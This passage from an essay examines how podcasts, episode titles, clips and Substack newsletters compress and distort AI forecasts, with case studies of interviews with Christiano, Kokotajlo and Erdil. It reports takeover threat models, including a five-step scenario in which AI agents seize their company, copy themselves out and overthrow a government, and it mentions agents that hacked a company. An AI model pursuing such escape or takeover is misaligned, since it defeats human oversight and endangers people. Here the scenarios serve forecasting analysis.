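The formula also applies to sceptics. If ten of them rely on the argument that AI companies lose too much money to keep growing, and investors keep funding the companies anyway, all ten will be wrong together. With a correlation of 0.6, their ten opinions count as about 1.6 independent ones.

Listening to both circuits would help a lot if one circuit's errors were independent of the other's. Ten guests from each would be worth about 3.1 independent opinions, compared with only 1.6 for twenty guests from a single circuit. But sceptics and believers often react to the same news about AI, so the gain would probably be different.

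Some hosts and publications present both sides, as Patel has by inviting Sutton, Karpathy and Erdil. Lawfare published Kannegieter's criticism of *Situational Awareness* eight months before it interviewed AI 2027's authors. The AI Futures Project linked to its critics and answered them at length, so its readers could easily find the other side. These examples do not include the strongest sceptics, such as Zitron, and they show only that audiences had the chance to hear someone who disagreed.

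Nobody appears to have published a network study of guests on AI podcasts. Such a study could link shows that shared a guest and check whether the shows fell into separate clusters. It would identify the guests who cross between clusters, but to find out which listeners do, researchers would need listening histories, which Spotify, Apple and YouTube hold but do not publish.

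## What interviews, episode titles and clips do to a forecast

A spread of probabilities over many dates is awkward to say aloud. In an interview, a guest usually gives only the part the host asks about. The host then writes a title and chooses clips. These steps can change a forecast a good deal without anyone saying anything false.

### From a distribution to a number

When Christiano first appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Patel described Christiano's timelines as "relatively modest", with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. That leaves 60% for later dates or never. Christiano could accurately have answered "some time after 2040" if Patel had asked for a single year, because his median falls there, and "yes" if Patel had asked whether it could happen by 2030. A listener could easily think those answers came from two people who disagree.

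Patel's description also leaves out the event being forecast. The two men had been discussing AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy. Christiano's 2026 forecast was for superintelligence, which is a different threshold, and this may account for part of the change from those figures.

In November 2026, Patel began by asking Christiano to assess "our situation today". Christiano first answered without percentages. He saw a "reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year, and thought it "quite likely" that people would lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. He gave the 10% figure only after two more questions.

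Asking for a number was sensible, because people interpret phrases like "reasonable chance" very differently. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent, describes how his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved this wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

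But a number means little without an event, a deadline and any condition attached to it. Five of Christiano's estimates came out within a week, in the Toronto lecture (as Wilkins quotes it) and on the podcast:

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe 20 percent" (lecture) | Misaligned AI leaves you dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage | One year | None stated |
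| "Something like a coin flip" (lecture) | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| Nearer 10% than 1% (podcast) | AI takeover | One year | None stated |
| "Significantly more than" 10% (podcast) | AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed, without precautions that slow them down much |
| "Maybe" 1 in 3 (podcast) | Superintelligence | One year | Developers do not slow down |

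These estimates could all be consistent. Christiano's 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence assumes that developers don't slow down, but his 10% chance of takeover allows for the possibility that they do. Dividing 10% by 1 in 3 therefore doesn't show that he sees a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives.

Wilkins made a similar mistake when he opened his story by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds people get of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". In the quotation that follows, Christiano gave no deadline and applied the coin-flip odds only to the fastest path, which was close to the worst case he described.

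### From a number to a story

The passage with all three of the podcast's estimates is 77 words long, about half a minute of speech. Patel and Christiano then spent nearly 15 minutes on a chapter about how a takeover could happen. When Häggström summarized the episode the next day, he retold the story and kept the period of 6 to 12 months, but left out all the percentages. His summary is consistent with stories being easier to remember than numbers, though he is only one reader.

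Picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People tended to rate the result they had imagined as more likely (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978).

Adding detail to a claim can make it seem more probable, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability that one of them does. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose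 the second. The extra detail fits the description of Linda, and people seem to judge probability partly by fit.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high because the invasion gave them a reason for the suspension, even though both events together are less probable than the suspension alone.

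This experiment is closer to listening to a podcast than the Linda problem is, because each analyst saw only one version, and a listener usually hears a scenario without a plainer version to compare it with. But the analysts read a single sentence, and both averages were below 1%. The experiment doesn't show how much a 15-minute account would change the mind of someone who already thinks about AI every day.

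A simple calculation shows how quickly detail reduces probability. Häggström's retelling of Christiano's scenario has roughly five steps:

1. AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly.
2. A swarm of agents gains effective control of the company that made it.
3. The swarm copies itself out.
4. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet.
5. They overthrow the government.

If a forecast has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A listener who finds each step likely may wrongly conclude that the whole story is likely.

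The 80% is an assumption, and the words "given that all the earlier ones have happened" make a big difference. For example, AI agents that had already gained control of their company would probably find it easy to copy themselves out. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the others has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 65%. A critic who estimates each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened will usually get a total that is too low.

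AI could also take over in some other way, so a takeover is at least as likely as any one takeover scenario, and perhaps much more likely. Someone who dismisses the risk because a particular story has too many steps is making the opposite of the mistake the students made about Linda.

Tversky and Kahneman found that asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the conjunction fallacy. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, about 65% of people gave a higher figure for the combination. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only about 25% did. A podcast host could similarly ask a guest in how many of 100 possible futures AI takes over, and in how many it does so in the way the guest has just described.

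### Titles and headlines

The phrase "12 months away" in Patel's title seems to come from a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, in which Christiano considered it urgent to find out whether AI able to overthrow the government was three, six or 12 months away. Patel picked the longest of the three periods, so his title was no more alarming about timing than what Christiano said. His heading for the first chapter is slightly stronger because it uses "<12 months".

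The title is a weaker guide to probability. A 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year leaves a 2 in 3 chance that it takes longer, even if no developer slows down. The word "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 90% chance. In *Can > Will* (2013), the psychologists Teigen and Filkuková found that people use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a range, but that readers assume such outcomes are fairly probable. Patel may have meant "could" as a hedge, but some readers may not have read it that way.

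The title is also about AIs that "can" overthrow the government, which is a claim about ability. Journalists who covered the Toronto lecture were less careful. Dellinger's (2026) Gizmodo article has two headlines. Readers who open the article see that an AI accident is "the most likely thing to kill them", while those who find it through a search engine or a shared link see *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*.

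Christiano told the lecture audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for "most people in this room". Newsweek's headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), replaced the people in the room with "you", although Gibbs quoted the whole sentence directly below. The claim also sounds stronger than it is, because the most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below half. Heart disease is the most common cause of death in the US, but it accounts for only about a fifth of deaths.

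The headlines of all four news stories about Christiano that month called him an OpenAI board member, while the title of Patel's episode gave only Christiano's name. He had stressed on the podcast that he was speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin reported. His job is relevant because it gives him access to information that most people lack, but a reader who sees only the headline might think the board shares his estimate.

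Patel also puts a short, unattributed quotation under many of his titles. He chose "It would be hard for humanity to recover" for the Christiano episode and "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview about AI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face. Neither quotation contains a number or a date.

Patel subtitled the September 2026 episode on recursive self-improvement "We're nowhere near the ceiling", although the conversation began with reasons why progress might disappoint. John Schulman described a cycle in which people declare a new model to be AGI, but after a month or so "it starts to feel dumb". He thought this might keep happening. A subtitle drawn from his description would also have worked, but it would have suggested a very different episode.

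### Clips

Patel said in March 2025 that YouTube Shorts, brief vertical videos, had done more than anything else to grow his podcast, and he credited them with "basically at least half the growth of the podcast or something". He said "you would never have predicted beforehand" that short clips would do this for a show whose appeal is its length.

Patel's wording suggests a rough guess about the show's growth, not about how people hear forecasts. People who discover the show through a clip and then listen to whole interviews will hear a forecast's conditions, but those who watch only the clip will not, and they don't count as growth. This second group is probably much larger, though Patel gave no figures for it. Many of the clips may also have had nothing to do with AI, since his most popular guest is a historian.

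A short clip can include a forecast's conditions. Christiano's three estimates, with every "if" and "maybe", would fill about half of a one-minute clip, and YouTube has allowed Shorts of up to three minutes since October 2024. An editor might still begin with the takeover scenario, or stop after "10%", to make the clip punchier.

Patel's way of working may unintentionally encourage this. He recruited some of his editors through a competition to make clips of the show, and said he looked for people who were "really data-oriented". One had worked for one of MrBeast's channels; MrBeast is a YouTube star known for studying what keeps people watching. Editors who check which clips do well will learn to make more like them, and a sentence that needs three minutes of context is unlikely to do well. By September 2026, according to a sponsor's message, an AI agent was using a file of Patel's preferences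 to suggest "top clip candidates", which Patel still reviewed himself.

Patel seems to have had mixed feelings about promoting his episodes. Bricken recalled that Patel shared details of the thumbnail and title he wanted for their 2024 episode, but "kind of just hated" having to optimize them. Patel also thinks people trying to start similar shows consistently put too little time into distribution.

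No one appears to have counted how often clips omit or keep the conditions that guests attach to their forecasts. To test whether clips distort forecasts, researchers could collect a year of clips, find each passage in the full transcript and count how often the clip left out a condition that the guest stated in the next few sentences. They would also need to count how often clips kept conditions that the guest could have left out.

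### Whether people prefer confident advice

Some experiments suggest that a guest who sounds certain has an advantage. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) showed people two imaginary financial advisers' estimates of the probability that various shares would rise. The advisers were right about the direction equally often, but one gave more extreme probabilities than this record justified. People tended to prefer that adviser and to consider them more knowledgeable. Price and Stone called this a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

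The shortcut can cost a client money. If both advisers are right three times out of four, the one who says "75%" is well calibrated, while the one who says "95%" implies one mistake in 20 predictions and makes five. A client who bets heavily because of the 95% figure will lose more than expected, even though the two advisers are equally good at picking shares.

Confidence hurts a speaker's credibility when people find out about the speaker's mistakes. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people read trial testimony. At first, a witness who was sure of everything seemed more credible than one who admitted being unsure about a minor detail. Once readers learned that both witnesses had got that detail wrong, they found the less confident one more credible. They seem to have reasoned that the less confident witness knew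 the limits of what he or she had seen.

Tenney and another group of colleagues found an important exception in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019). People judged possible collaborators and advisers who expressed either overconfidence or caution, through their words or their manner. The overconfident ones made a better first impression either way. After people saw how the candidates had actually performed, they rated those who had made overconfident claims in words lower than the cautious ones. Those who had shown overconfidence only through their manner, which is harder to hold someone to, were still rated higher.

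Despite these findings, a guest who gives honest ranges may not lose credibility. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separates uncertainty about an event from an adviser's lack of confidence in the advice, which earlier studies had tended to mix. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice and predicted uncertain events, such as the results of sports games. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain.

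By this standard, Christiano expressed himself well when he gave an uncertain forecast, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk," without apologizing for it. A cautious forecaster doesn't have to sound hesitant, and a host who values confidence could invite someone like him without sacrificing calibration. Forecasters who keep saying that nobody can know may lose listeners because they sound unsure of themselves, not because they give wide ranges.

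Participants in these experiments typically saw a short piece of advice from a stranger, with little else to judge it by, and none saw anything like a three-hour interview. A podcast listener hears the guest's reasons, hears the host question them and may know the guest's past work, so the guest's confidence should matter less as a clue. But a long video shows much more of a guest's manner than a line of text does, and overconfidence seems hardest to punish when people express it through their manner.

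The biggest difference is how soon people find out who was right. Tenney's participants learned about the mistakes during the experiment. A listener who hears a forecast about 2029 has to wait years and then remember who made it, and guests don't often make predictions that anyone can check sooner. An AI forecaster on a podcast may therefore be more like Price and Stone's confident adviser than Tenney's discredited witness, at least until the forecasts can be checked.

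### What a long conversation can add

A long interview leaves time for questions about the less likely parts of a forecast. Patel opened the September 2026 episode by asking three researchers to imagine that it was 2036 and superintelligence had not transformed the world. He asked them for the most likely technical reason, leaving aside wars and bans.

Beren Millidge suggested that AI might become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment without those skills carrying over to the real world, though he thought this unlikely. Schulman said that AI might remain limited by its weakest skill, so that even a model that writes far more code than a person does would not make a researcher 100 times more productive. Charlie O'Neill wondered how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If they remain far below it, running millions of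 copies may not help as much as people expect.

Guests can answer the question without giving up their own forecasts, because they only have to explain a future they think is less likely. Listeners then get a concrete picture of slow progress as well as fast progress. If stories make events seem more likely, hearing both makes that effect less one-sided. The same episode ends with a chapter called "Rapid-fire timelines", so guests have to describe a range of outcomes and also reduce it to a date.

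Some of Patel's chapter headings for the AI 2027 interview, such as "Forecasting 2025 and 2026" and "Mid-2027 branch point", follow the order of the scenario. But he also spent 25 minutes debating the intelligence explosion with the scenario's authors, much longer than most news programmes could give to one disputed step.

Listeners can also respond to a forecast. Eleven days after publishing his own forecast of superintelligence by 2030, Patel released an episode replying to objections, in which his general manager, Max Farrens, read out comments. A reader called Jim wrote that he used AI in his job every day and that Patel's description was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel largely agreed about today's models, but his claim was about what automated AI research would produce later, which a reader who had seen only the date would not have known.

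### The Kokotajlo–Erdil debate

The conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is a good test of the format because the two gave quite different probabilities and the host, Patel, had a strong view of his own. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years.

Kokotajlo began his first answer by correcting this. He did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. He said that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless AI companies slow down substantially. This restored a condition that Patel had left out and replaced death with loss of control. If Patel had made the statement in an article, Kokotajlo would have had to ask for a correction after people had read it.

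Erdil had spoken first and explained why he gave a lower probability to a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI research while the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AIs would use the same resources more efficiently to produce still better AIs, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give the scenario much credence, and put its probability at "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years.

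In the episode's description, Patel gave Erdil's figure as about 20% before 2029. This is the top of the range Erdil gave in that answer, with an earlier deadline. Three years from the release date would be late November 2029, while "before 2029" leaves only about 25 months. If the chance were spread evenly over the three years, 10–20% would become roughly 7–14% by the end of 2028. The difference is small, but it makes the two guests' forecasts look closer than they sounded.

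Going from 20% to 50% multiplies a forecast by two and a half, while going from 10% to 50% multiplies it by five. Such an increase hardly matters for some decisions, since a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion would already justify a plan for one, and both guests wanted a plan. It may matter a lot for others, such as whether to pause AI development. Erdil argued that it was too early to pause, which is easier to defend at 10% than at 50%.

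Kokotajlo's date changed in a similar way between the conversation and the description. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, but said it might be 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would then "more likely than not" accelerate a lot. If the first step has a 55% chance and the second an 80% chance, the chance of both is 44%, even before allowing for the time the acceleration would take. Patel's summary, that Kokotajlo "of course" expects superintelligence next year, is simpler and more confident than his answer.

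The conversation conveyed both forecasts better than its description did. Erdil, the guest with the longer timeline, gave vivid details too. He predicted that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed. Listeners will be able to check these concrete predictions within about a year.

### How guests disagree on Lex Fridman's show

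*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is the largest study of what guests say about AI risk on a podcast. The researchers used several language models together to extract arguments from transcripts of Lex Fridman's interviews. The models split each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They also filled in unstated premises that the argument needed. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

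The researchers extracted 1,943 conclusions, most of which rested on four to seven premises. On existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its future, 106 conclusions were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, and in 82% of the 9,182 pairs, one person could not consistently hold both. The figure was 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships.

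On existential risk and jobs, the two sides disagreed mainly about cause and effect and about what will happen next. Values and definitions mattered more when guests discussed whether a relationship with an AI companion can be real. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts.

Koçak and colleagues compared Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can't permanently control superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast powerful AI will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Erdil and Kokotajlo have the same kind of disagreement. Their probabilities differ mostly because they disagree about whether software progress can accelerate itself.

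An argument's structure matters as well as its length. LeCun argued by three parallel routes that catastrophic risks are manageable. If three independent routes each have a 40% chance of being sound, there is a 78% chance that at least one is. Yampolskiy's conclusion depended on a single nested argument, so a weak premise could do more damage. LeCun could still be wrong, because his routes may share a mistaken assumption, such as that AI will improve gradually enough for people to respond.

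Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 compared with 5.47. The researchers suggested that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length on this show. About 41% of all the premises in the study were claims about current facts, many of them undisputed, so it would be wrong to multiply the premises' probabilities together as one might for the steps of a takeover scenario.

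The study supports the case for long interviews, since researchers could not have reconstructed these arguments from titles or one-minute clips. Even in Fridman's interviews, though, about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Guests stated 95% of their forecasts but only about two-thirds of their causal beliefs, although they often disagreed because of those beliefs. A host who wants to know why two guests disagree should therefore spend less time asking for dates and more time asking what would cause the events they predict.

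The researchers did not judge whether the arguments were sound or the forecasts accurate. They counted conclusions rather than people, so a guest who talked about existential risk for two hours could contribute many more conclusions than a guest who mentioned it briefly. Because they studied a single podcast, their results depend on whom Fridman invited.

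## How newsletters select and reward forecasts

A newsletter writer doesn't need a host's invitation. Anyone can publish a forecast on Substack the day they think of it, and whether it spreads depends on readers, links from other writers and Substack's own promotion. This avoids any bias hosts have towards confident and vivid forecasters, but the ways newsletters gain readers and money could create another.

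### How Substack makes money and finds readers

Publishing on Substack is free. If a writer charges for subscriptions, Substack keeps 10% of the revenue and the payment company Stripe deducts its own fee (Christison, *What is Substack?*, 2026). Inferse's *Substack in 2026* (2026) gives the minimum US price as $5 a month or $30 a year. A thousand subscribers at $10 a month would bring in $120,000 a year, of which Substack would keep $12,000.

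Newsletter writers choose which posts are free, and can put a paywall partway through a post. In *Why everyone in media is freaking out about Substack*, Johnson (2026) puts the paywall straight after saying he doesn't think Substack is in decline, so non-subscribers can read his conclusion but not the rest of his argument. A forecaster who did the same would show everyone the predicted date but show only paying readers the reasons to doubt it.

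Writers also recommend each other's newsletters. Substack shows an author's recommendations to new subscribers, on homepages and in automated emails. In January 2022 about 10% of free subscriptions came through the company's network, which includes recommendations and its apps. Substack reported that this share rose to 40% within the year. *Upgrading Substack's recommendation network* (McKenzie and Monga, 2024) reports that by February 2024 the network accounted for half of all new subscriptions but only a quarter of new paid ones.

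These shares imply that people who arrived by other routes were three times as likely to pay. The gap was far larger for Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a leading business newsletter. Recommendations brought in 78% of his new subscribers but only 11% of his paid ones. If both figures cover the same period, readers who found him some other way were almost 30 times as likely to pay.

One reason may be that accepting a recommendation takes almost no effort. *What Substack Doesn't Tell You About Your Subscribers* describes how Substack's statistics combine people who accept a suggestion while signing up for something else with people who look for new newsletters. A newsletter can therefore have many more subscribers than people who read its forecasts.

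Substack earns nothing from subscriptions to free newsletters, so it has a reason to promote paid ones. michael-dean-k (2026), who writes on the platform, argues in *January 2026* that it does promote them, and recalls old posts suddenly spreading after a month in which many people started to pay. Substack had just caught its fastest-growing account using fake subscriptions to get more promotion.

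The academic who writes Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and politics, had no interest in charging but added paid subscriptions in July 2026 to reach more people. All the research stayed free, and within a week the newsletter was 18th on Substack's list of rising technology publications. But Tyler Cowen had praised its research on Marginal Revolution at about the same time, so the new subscriptions may not explain the ranking. Substack may favour newsletters that people pay for, but those need not be the ones with the boldest forecasts.

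### What makes readers pay

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, has been unusually open about his subscriptions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2025), he recalls a burst of paid subscriptions when he started the newsletter and The New York Times covered it. A year later, those subscribers began to cancel or let their credit cards expire. New subscribers didn't fully replace them, and the total fell every year from 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive 2024 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2024) reports that his free audience kept growing by about 20,000 a year while his paid total fell by about 500. He had asked Substack to remove its pop-ups and teasers for paid posts, which may have lost him some subscribers.

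None of the 12 posts he reserved for paying subscribers in 2024 was about AI. They included two about parenthood, one about polyamory and one about ranking historical figures.

Other newsletters also grow in bursts. Read Max, which covers technology and culture, gained about 600 paid subscribers between one October and the following February, then about 200 over the next eight months. A burst is worth less if the new subscribers soon cancel. If a fraction *c* of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscription lasts 1/*c* months.

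Suppose an alarming forecast attracts 100 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and 10% of the remaining subscribers cancel each month. They stay for 10 months on average and pay $10,000 in total. A careful post that attracts only 20 subscribers earns the same if 2% cancel each month, because they stay for 50 months on average. But the alarming forecast earns the money much sooner and does more to raise the newsletter's rank on a list of rising newsletters. These cancellation rates are examples, and no newsletter seems to have published figures on how long people stay after subscribing because of a bold forecast.

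Substack also rewards writers who post often. Justin Gage, founder of the newsletter Technically, said in an interview cited in Sacra's *Substack's Discovery-Driven Monetization* that new posts were still his main source of growth, because each one gives readers something to forward. He added that he was partly guessing, because Substack had no graph showing where his recent subscribers came from.

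Frequent posting leaves less time for checking. Zvi Mowshowitz usually publishes five posts a week, and wrote in *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he was working a full seven-day schedule and was still behind. He warns readers of Don't Worry About the Vase that his speed makes corrections common. He makes them on the website, so email-only readers miss them unless he repeats them in a later post. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he has also started asking an AI model to look for errors before he publishes, which has improved the posts but slowed him down.

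Comments can make writers more careful, because readers can challenge a forecast directly below it. In 2026 Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that employment in these jobs should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet in which Alexander would lose $1,000 or win $3,000.

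The offer matched Alexander's odds, since his expected gain would be 0.25 × $3,000 − 0.75 × $1,000 = $0. But a bet on employment would have tested a different event, because AI can be intelligent enough for a job before any employer uses it. Readers could see the difference because Alexander had defined his terms. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* similarly defines one kind of superintelligence in vivid terms that are also precise enough to argue about: AI that could fit a century of technological progress into a year if it controlled its own labs and factories.

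### Writers with other jobs

Subscription money probably matters less to AI writers who earn a living in other ways. Three of the best-known newsletters offer paying readers fairly modest extras:

| Newsletter | Writer | Extras for paying readers |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | Scott Alexander | One or two more articles a month, private discussion threads, some early drafts |
| Don't Worry About the Vase | Zvi Mowshowitz | None |
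| Import AI | Jack Clark | Commenting, early access to special essays |

Mowshowitz asks people not to pay unless they want to give him money and can afford it. He also consults for $1,000 an hour, and people can hire him to write a post. A post usually takes three hours, or $3,000, if he already knows what he wants to say. Commissions could affect which subjects he covers, but there is no sign that a commission has changed a forecast.

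As a digest writer, Mowshowitz has some of the power of a podcast host, because he decides whose forecasts his readers hear about. In *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thanked readers for trusting him to curate information and again recommended Patel's interview with Christiano, which he had summarized six days earlier. In *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he told readers he was going to a conference in Washington to give a talk on keeping up with AI in limited time. People with little time are probably the most likely to rely on a digest without checking it against the original.

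Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist, writes the newsletter Import AI. According to his website, it reaches 70,000 people a week, and he presents it as part of an effort to make AI understandable to many people. He can learn things at Anthropic that independent writers can't, but he probably isn't free to publish most of them. Anthropic benefits when investors and governments expect AI to become very powerful.

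Dean Ball was publishing Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI policy, when he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025. He helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, which came out in July, then left in August and returned to his newsletter. The newsletter may have helped officials notice him, but he also worked at a think tank, which is a common route into government. Either way, he could bring his expectations about AI to the White House even if no one there read his posts.

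Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, writes the newsletter Rising Tide. In 2025 she argued that even people with "long" timelines had begun to expect human-level AI within a decade or two. Her argument gave policymakers a reason to prepare without first deciding which forecast was right.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, partly because organizations are slow to adopt new technology. TIME put both on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and their book *AI Snake Oil* came out in 2024. Their success shows that writers can win a wide audience while arguing against imminent superintelligence. It is weaker evidence that readers reward caution, because the newsletter was originally called *AI Snake Oil* too, a phrase as confident and vivid as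 any in a takeover scenario.

### Mowshowitz's summary of the Christiano interview

Mowshowitz published his summary of Patel's interview with Christiano four days after the episode came out. He kept all nine of Patel's chapter headings and quoted Christiano at length, including the passage with all three estimates for the next year. He also quoted Patel's show notes, including the condition "absent any slowing down".

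Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the takeover risk is less complete. It omits Christiano's overall estimate, which was nearer 10% than 1%, and gives only the estimate for the case where developers don't slow down significantly. Christiano put that risk at "significantly more" than 10%, and Mowshowitz wrote only "more than 10%", which is milder. But Mowshowitz added that a slowdown seemed unlikely, which made the condition almost irrelevant.

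This addition can change the overall risk a lot. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 20% at full speed and 2% with a slowdown. An overall risk of 10% then implies about a 56% chance of a slowdown, since 0.44 × 20% + 0.56 × 2% is about 10%. A second forecaster who accepts both risks but sees only a 10% chance of a slowdown will get an overall risk of about 18%. Although they agree about how dangerous AI is, their estimates differ because they expect companies and governments to act differently.

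Readers may not realize that the judgment about a slowdown is Mowshowitz's own. He explains at the start that his main bullet points report what people said and the nested ones contain his commentary. But the first part of the summary consists of ordinary paragraphs between quotations, and these mix paraphrase with opinion.

Mowshowitz also reordered the conversation in his summary, putting two later passages before Christiano's figures, including a remark that it would be "insane" if AI that can overthrow the government were six months away. He marked the joins only with ellipses, which readers would normally take to mean that he had left something out. He also replaced Patel's questions with one of his own, so readers can't see that Christiano gave the figures only when Patel asked.

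The 50% chance of disaster in the opening paragraph may come from another source. Mowshowitz doesn't identify one, but the figure resembles Christiano's coin-flip odds from the Toronto lectures, which Mowshowitz links to just below.

Some of his changes made the forecast less alarming or easier to judge. He began by calling the risk "meaningful", which is milder than Christiano's "pretty severe". He also added that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. This history, which isn't in Patel's show notes, helps readers separate Christiano's long-held ideas about the danger from his recent change of mind about when it could arrive.

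Mowshowitz tells readers that he condenses and reformats quotations, usually without marking the changes, and that they should check the original when it matters. He links to the full transcript here, so they can easily do so.

### How readers find new writers

Patel concluded that discovery is "really efficient" because the writers a famous blogger discovers become widely known about a week later. But the blogger may have made them well known by linking to them. Or the blogger and everyone else may follow the same few people and so hear about new writers at almost the same time.

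Patel's own career doesn't fit his conclusion very well. Bricken recalled that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had shared one of Patel's early blog posts, and Patel agreed that this was his first big success. He said the post had no big insight that deserved so much attention, and that one of several similar posts had happened to catch "the right guy's attention". His podcast also had very few listeners at first, but he thinks this was mostly because he took a while to get better, which would mean that people weren't overlooking good work.

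Researchers could estimate how many good writers go unnoticed by asking two bloggers to list the new writers they think were worth reading that year. If each blogger names 10 writers and 8 names appear on both lists, there are probably about 10 × 10 / 8 = 12.5 such writers, so the bloggers have missed very few. If only one name appears on both lists, the estimate is 100. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking some and seeing how many they catch again.

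The method works only if the lists are independent. Two bloggers who read each other will tend to name the same people, which makes the estimate too low. A small network can therefore seem efficient at finding good writers even if it misses most of those outside it. Patel and Douglas both said "world is small" when they recalled how fast *Situational Awareness* had spread.

Recommendations on Substack could strengthen a network like this. The blogger Jason Collins recommends both Mowshowitz and Alexander, so a reader who discovers one through Collins's blog may well discover the other. Substack reported that writers who recommend others are three times as likely to be recommended. Some may be returning favours, but active writers with many contacts would probably give and receive more recommendations anyway.

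New writers may also find it harder to break in than they did when Patel told his story in March 2025. Substack announced its five millionth paid subscription that month but, as Johnson noted, had not announced its six millionth by December 2026. The journalist Casey Newton thinks the crowded market makes it harder for newcomers to gain momentum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsletter Boom Under Scrutiny as Substack and Beehiiv Face Doubts* (2026). Substack's finance chief denied that growth was slowing but wouldn't give numbers.

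Established writers may hardly notice a slowdown. In *The future of media belongs to the Sickos*, Morris and Nir (2026) reported that their political newsletters, Strength In Numbers and The Downballot, had each just finished their best quarter ever. If readers have reached the limit of what they will pay for, the forecasters they already follow have an advantage over equally accurate newcomers.

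Patel wasn't sure that discovery works well. He had considered offering grants to promising bloggers but doubted he could find hidden talent, because people seemed to notice the good bloggers anyway. Douglas suggested instead paying writers to spend two months in San Francisco, where they could meet people and improve. Patel agreed that it might be a mistake to judge people only on what they had already written. The stay would also introduce them to the people whose links can make a newsletter famous.

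## Are confident and vivid forecasters less accurate?

The strongest evidence that confident forecasters do worse comes from research on political forecasting. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. Over two decades, 284 experts gave him 27,450 judgments about the future. They answered in private and Tetlock promised them anonymity, so they had no audience to impress.

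### Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs

The experts usually divided their probabilities among three possible outcomes. Tetlock scored their calibration and their discrimination, meaning how much they gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't. A forecaster can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in a city where it rains on 30% of days has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

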